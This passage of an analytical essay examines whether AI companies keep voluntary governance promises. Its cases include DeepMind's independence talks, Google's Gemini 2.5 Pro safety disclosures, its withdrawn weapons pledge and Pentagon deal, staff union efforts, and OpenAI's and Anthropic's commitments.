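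Mallaby's account has limits as evidence. He spoke to other people too, but he spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and the publisher advertises the book's "unprecedented access". Hassabis was a party to the negotiation and did not get what he wanted, so he has an interest in a version in which DeepMind's leaders fought hard for independence. The book does give credit to others. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong notes that Suleyman was the keenest of the leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

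Reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, five years before the book appeared, separately supports the broad outline of the talks. According to the summary of that reporting in Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, DeepMind's options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. This confirms that DeepMind sought independence, but it is weaker support for the details of what Pichai proposed in early 2017.

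Mallaby is pessimistic about attempts to govern AI from inside or outside the industry. The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know*, a review of the book, lists the health panel among failed governance experiments, along with OpenAI's non-profit board and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The comparison is fair in that none of these gave outsiders lasting control over a company, but they failed in different ways. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive and used it, but he returned within days. The health panel never had that power, so its end shows little about how a stronger body would have fared.

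DeepMind never got the board it had proposed. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. In August 2026, Hassabis handed daily management of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Pichai and does not have the chief executive title, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

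## Do later AI company commitments repeat the pattern?

The Wire's review compared DeepMind's health panel with OpenAI's board. The critics of Google's later conduct cited below did not base their arguments on DeepMind Health, so the parallels with Streams are inferences from the facts of each case. A case repeats the pattern if a company made a public promise that the people relying on it could not enforce, and the company then set the promise aside for new plans or the promise turned out to mean less than people had thought.

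### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about their most capable AI models. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on its capabilities and risks, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, free to anyone, and published nothing about safety tests. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card, which describes how a model was built and tested, because Google considered the release "experimental". On 9 April, Google did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests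 advanced models, had been involved. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google DeepMind rejected the accusation. A spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

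PauseAI says that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly violated its promise to explain the role of governments. The second complaint is stronger. Google could have kept the first promise by testing the model thoroughly in March, even if it published nothing. But it took five months to confirm the institute's involvement, and did so only after the lawmakers had complained. Google's best defence is that the promise to explain had no deadline.

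The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its testers. DeepMind Health's reviewers made much the same request in 2018, when they asked what "never be connected" meant. In both disputes, the company could maintain that it had kept its promise, and outsiders could reasonably think it hadn't, because a term was left undefined. The Gemini dispute differs in that Google had signed the Seoul commitments itself, and there is no sign that an owner overruled the people who made the promise.

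Nolan (2025) reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments did have some effect, though. The companies had also promised to publish policies for handling severe risks, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve that have done so, including Google DeepMind, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

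### The weapons pledge

Google's promise about weapons was much clearer. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone surveillance. Google responded with AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those prohibitions in February 2025.

Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later defended the change in an interview, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said that Google's principles had not changed and had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This fairly describes part of the 2018 text but omits the list of uses that Google ruled out whatever their benefits.

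The weapons pledge was clear and Google withdrew it openly, whereas DeepMind never formally withdrew its health pledge. But employees and the public had no more power to keep the weapons pledge in place than patients had to keep Streams out of Google.

### The Pentagon deal

In April 2026, 14 months after dropping the pledge, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The Pentagon had been pressing AI companies to accept such terms, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed similar deals, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). "Lawful" is a weak limit because, as Platformer points out, no federal statute addresses autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for surveillance with AI.

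Google's contract reportedly states that the government "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Google's management told staff that supplying its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. Fortune (2026) noted that Google had gone ahead despite strong opposition, which raised the question of whether employees have any real power over how others use the technology they build.

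Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June because of the deal. His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a 25-page proposal he had sent to Hassabis. It would have set limits on targeting without human control and on AI profiling of people not already under investigation, and created a review body of seven senior staff. Like DeepMind's health panel, this body could only have advised. But Google would have had to tell its AI staff every year about any case in which it overruled the body, and could not have closed it without giving advance notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. The health panel had no such protection. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, and Turner says it sat unattended until Google signed the deal.

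Turner draws his own parallel with DeepMind's failed attempt to win a semi-independent board. He also writes that when Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, it promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. If so, the Pentagon deal resembles the health episode more closely than the Gemini dispute does, because DeepMind's founders had accepted an assurance and Google's plans later changed. When an interviewer asked Hassabis about the promise, he did not dispute it, but he denied that he had compromised.

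In 2018 DeepMind had also signed a public pledge not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and nobody had withdrawn it. Turner thinks that supplying an unrestricted model to a military that wants such weapons looks a lot like support. One could reply that selling a general-purpose model without a binding ban is different from helping to build a weapon. It is unclear from the pledge which reading is right, and if the model runs on classified networks, Google may never learn how the military uses it. Google still has some internal checks. In February 2026 it withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

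DeepMind staff in London responded to the deal by launching a union drive in May. Another engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over military contracts in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which resolves such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by *WIRED*. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith from the start.

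*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that would let militaries automate killing. They are seeking an agreement that would be harder for management to drop than a published principle. Winning the ballot would not secure it, because compulsory recognition under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to anything more.

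### DeepMind without its own chief executive

Google gave a new assurance about DeepMind's independence in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. A Google spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Koray Kavukcuoglu, and denied that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works.

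Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, disagreed and said the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google also had an obvious reason to want tighter control, since it had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and lost several prominent researchers.

Like Suleyman's 2016 statement that DeepMind operated autonomously, the 2026 assurance describes an arrangement that Google is not bound to keep. It is also narrow, because autonomy over research would not give DeepMind a say over which customers can use the results. In 2018 DeepMind said its health research would remain there, but that assurance lasted less than a year. This is a reason for caution, though so far nobody has shown that Google has broken the 2026 assurance.

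### Scores for 16 companies

Disputes like these reach the news because someone thinks a company behaved badly, so they are weak evidence of how often companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took a more systematic approach, scoring the 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

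The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that the documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest.

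The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and most of them scored zero in that area.

These scores measure public disclosure, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may protect its models well without describing how. A high score can also mislead. Google earned six of the seven points for public reporting, including the one for safety evaluations, but less than three months after the cut-off it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The researchers also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when the companies' other conduct worked against those steps. Meta received the point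 for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

An earlier, less formal record was more favorable to DeepMind. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks how AI companies handle safety. On 10 July 2024, according to the forum index *Frontier AI Companies*, he announced a page listing integrity incidents at the leading companies. In its short section on DeepMind, he gave the company some credit because, as far as he knew, it had mostly avoided being caught lying or breaking promises. He cautioned readers not to make too much of this, because he lived in the San Francisco area and heard more about Anthropic, and because companies that make more commitments have more chances to break them. The page also predates the Google disputes of 2025 and 2026.

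### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI promised that a non-profit would control the company so that its mission would come before profit. In December 2024, in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the company proposed a for-profit corporation that would run the business while the non-profit did charitable work. It said it needed more capital and that investors wanted a conventional structure. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the non-profit would keep control. Under the restructuring it completed that October, the non-profit holds about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors.

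The restructuring differed from DeepMind Health in an important way, because state officials with legal powers over charities could object before it took effect. Patients in the DeepMind case could turn to the data protection regulator, which had powers over how their records were used but not over who owned Streams.

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that AI companies do not always give way. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in its existing contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI meanwhile rushed to take its place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later sought to amend a deal he admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the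 Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) recounts.

Anthropic has been less firm about other promises. In May 2025 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and notes that no external body could object or impose consequences. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

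In November 2026 METR, an evaluator that Anthropic does not control, publicly criticised the company's risk report. DeepMind's health panel had also criticised its host, but Google could disband the panel.

### Ownership, competition and wording

Ownership is a good explanation of what happened to DeepMind Health, and it helps explain why DeepMind's staff could not stop the Pentagon deal. But it doesn't work as a general explanation. Google itself made the weapons pledge and signed the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic loosened its scaling policy even though it has no parent company.

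Vague wording explains why people can still argue about what "connected", "deployment" and "frontier model" mean, and why Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed about a quarter of the time. Clearer promises would make it easier to catch a company that broke one, but would not necessarily stop a company from withdrawing them. Google deleted its list of prohibited applications even though the list was fairly clear.

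Competition accounts for more of the cases. Kaplan gave it as a reason for Anthropic's retreat, and two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted something similar in July 2024. They argued that such safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not accept commitments that reduce their returns. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes both the prediction and Kaplan's remark. In the military cases, the pressure came from both a powerful customer and rivals willing to serve it. DeepMind Health fits this explanation less well. DeepMind said it was moving Streams so that the app could reach more hospitals, and there is little evidence that pressure from a competitor caused the move.

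Commercial pressure, including the pull of a larger market, is probably the best single explanation of why companies retreat from their commitments. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic resisted the Pentagon when other companies facing similar demands did not. Anthropic's limits were specific and already in a contract, which gave it something definite to defend. Its leaders were also willing to lose the government's business. With only one such case, it is hard to tell how much the contract mattered and how much the leaders did.
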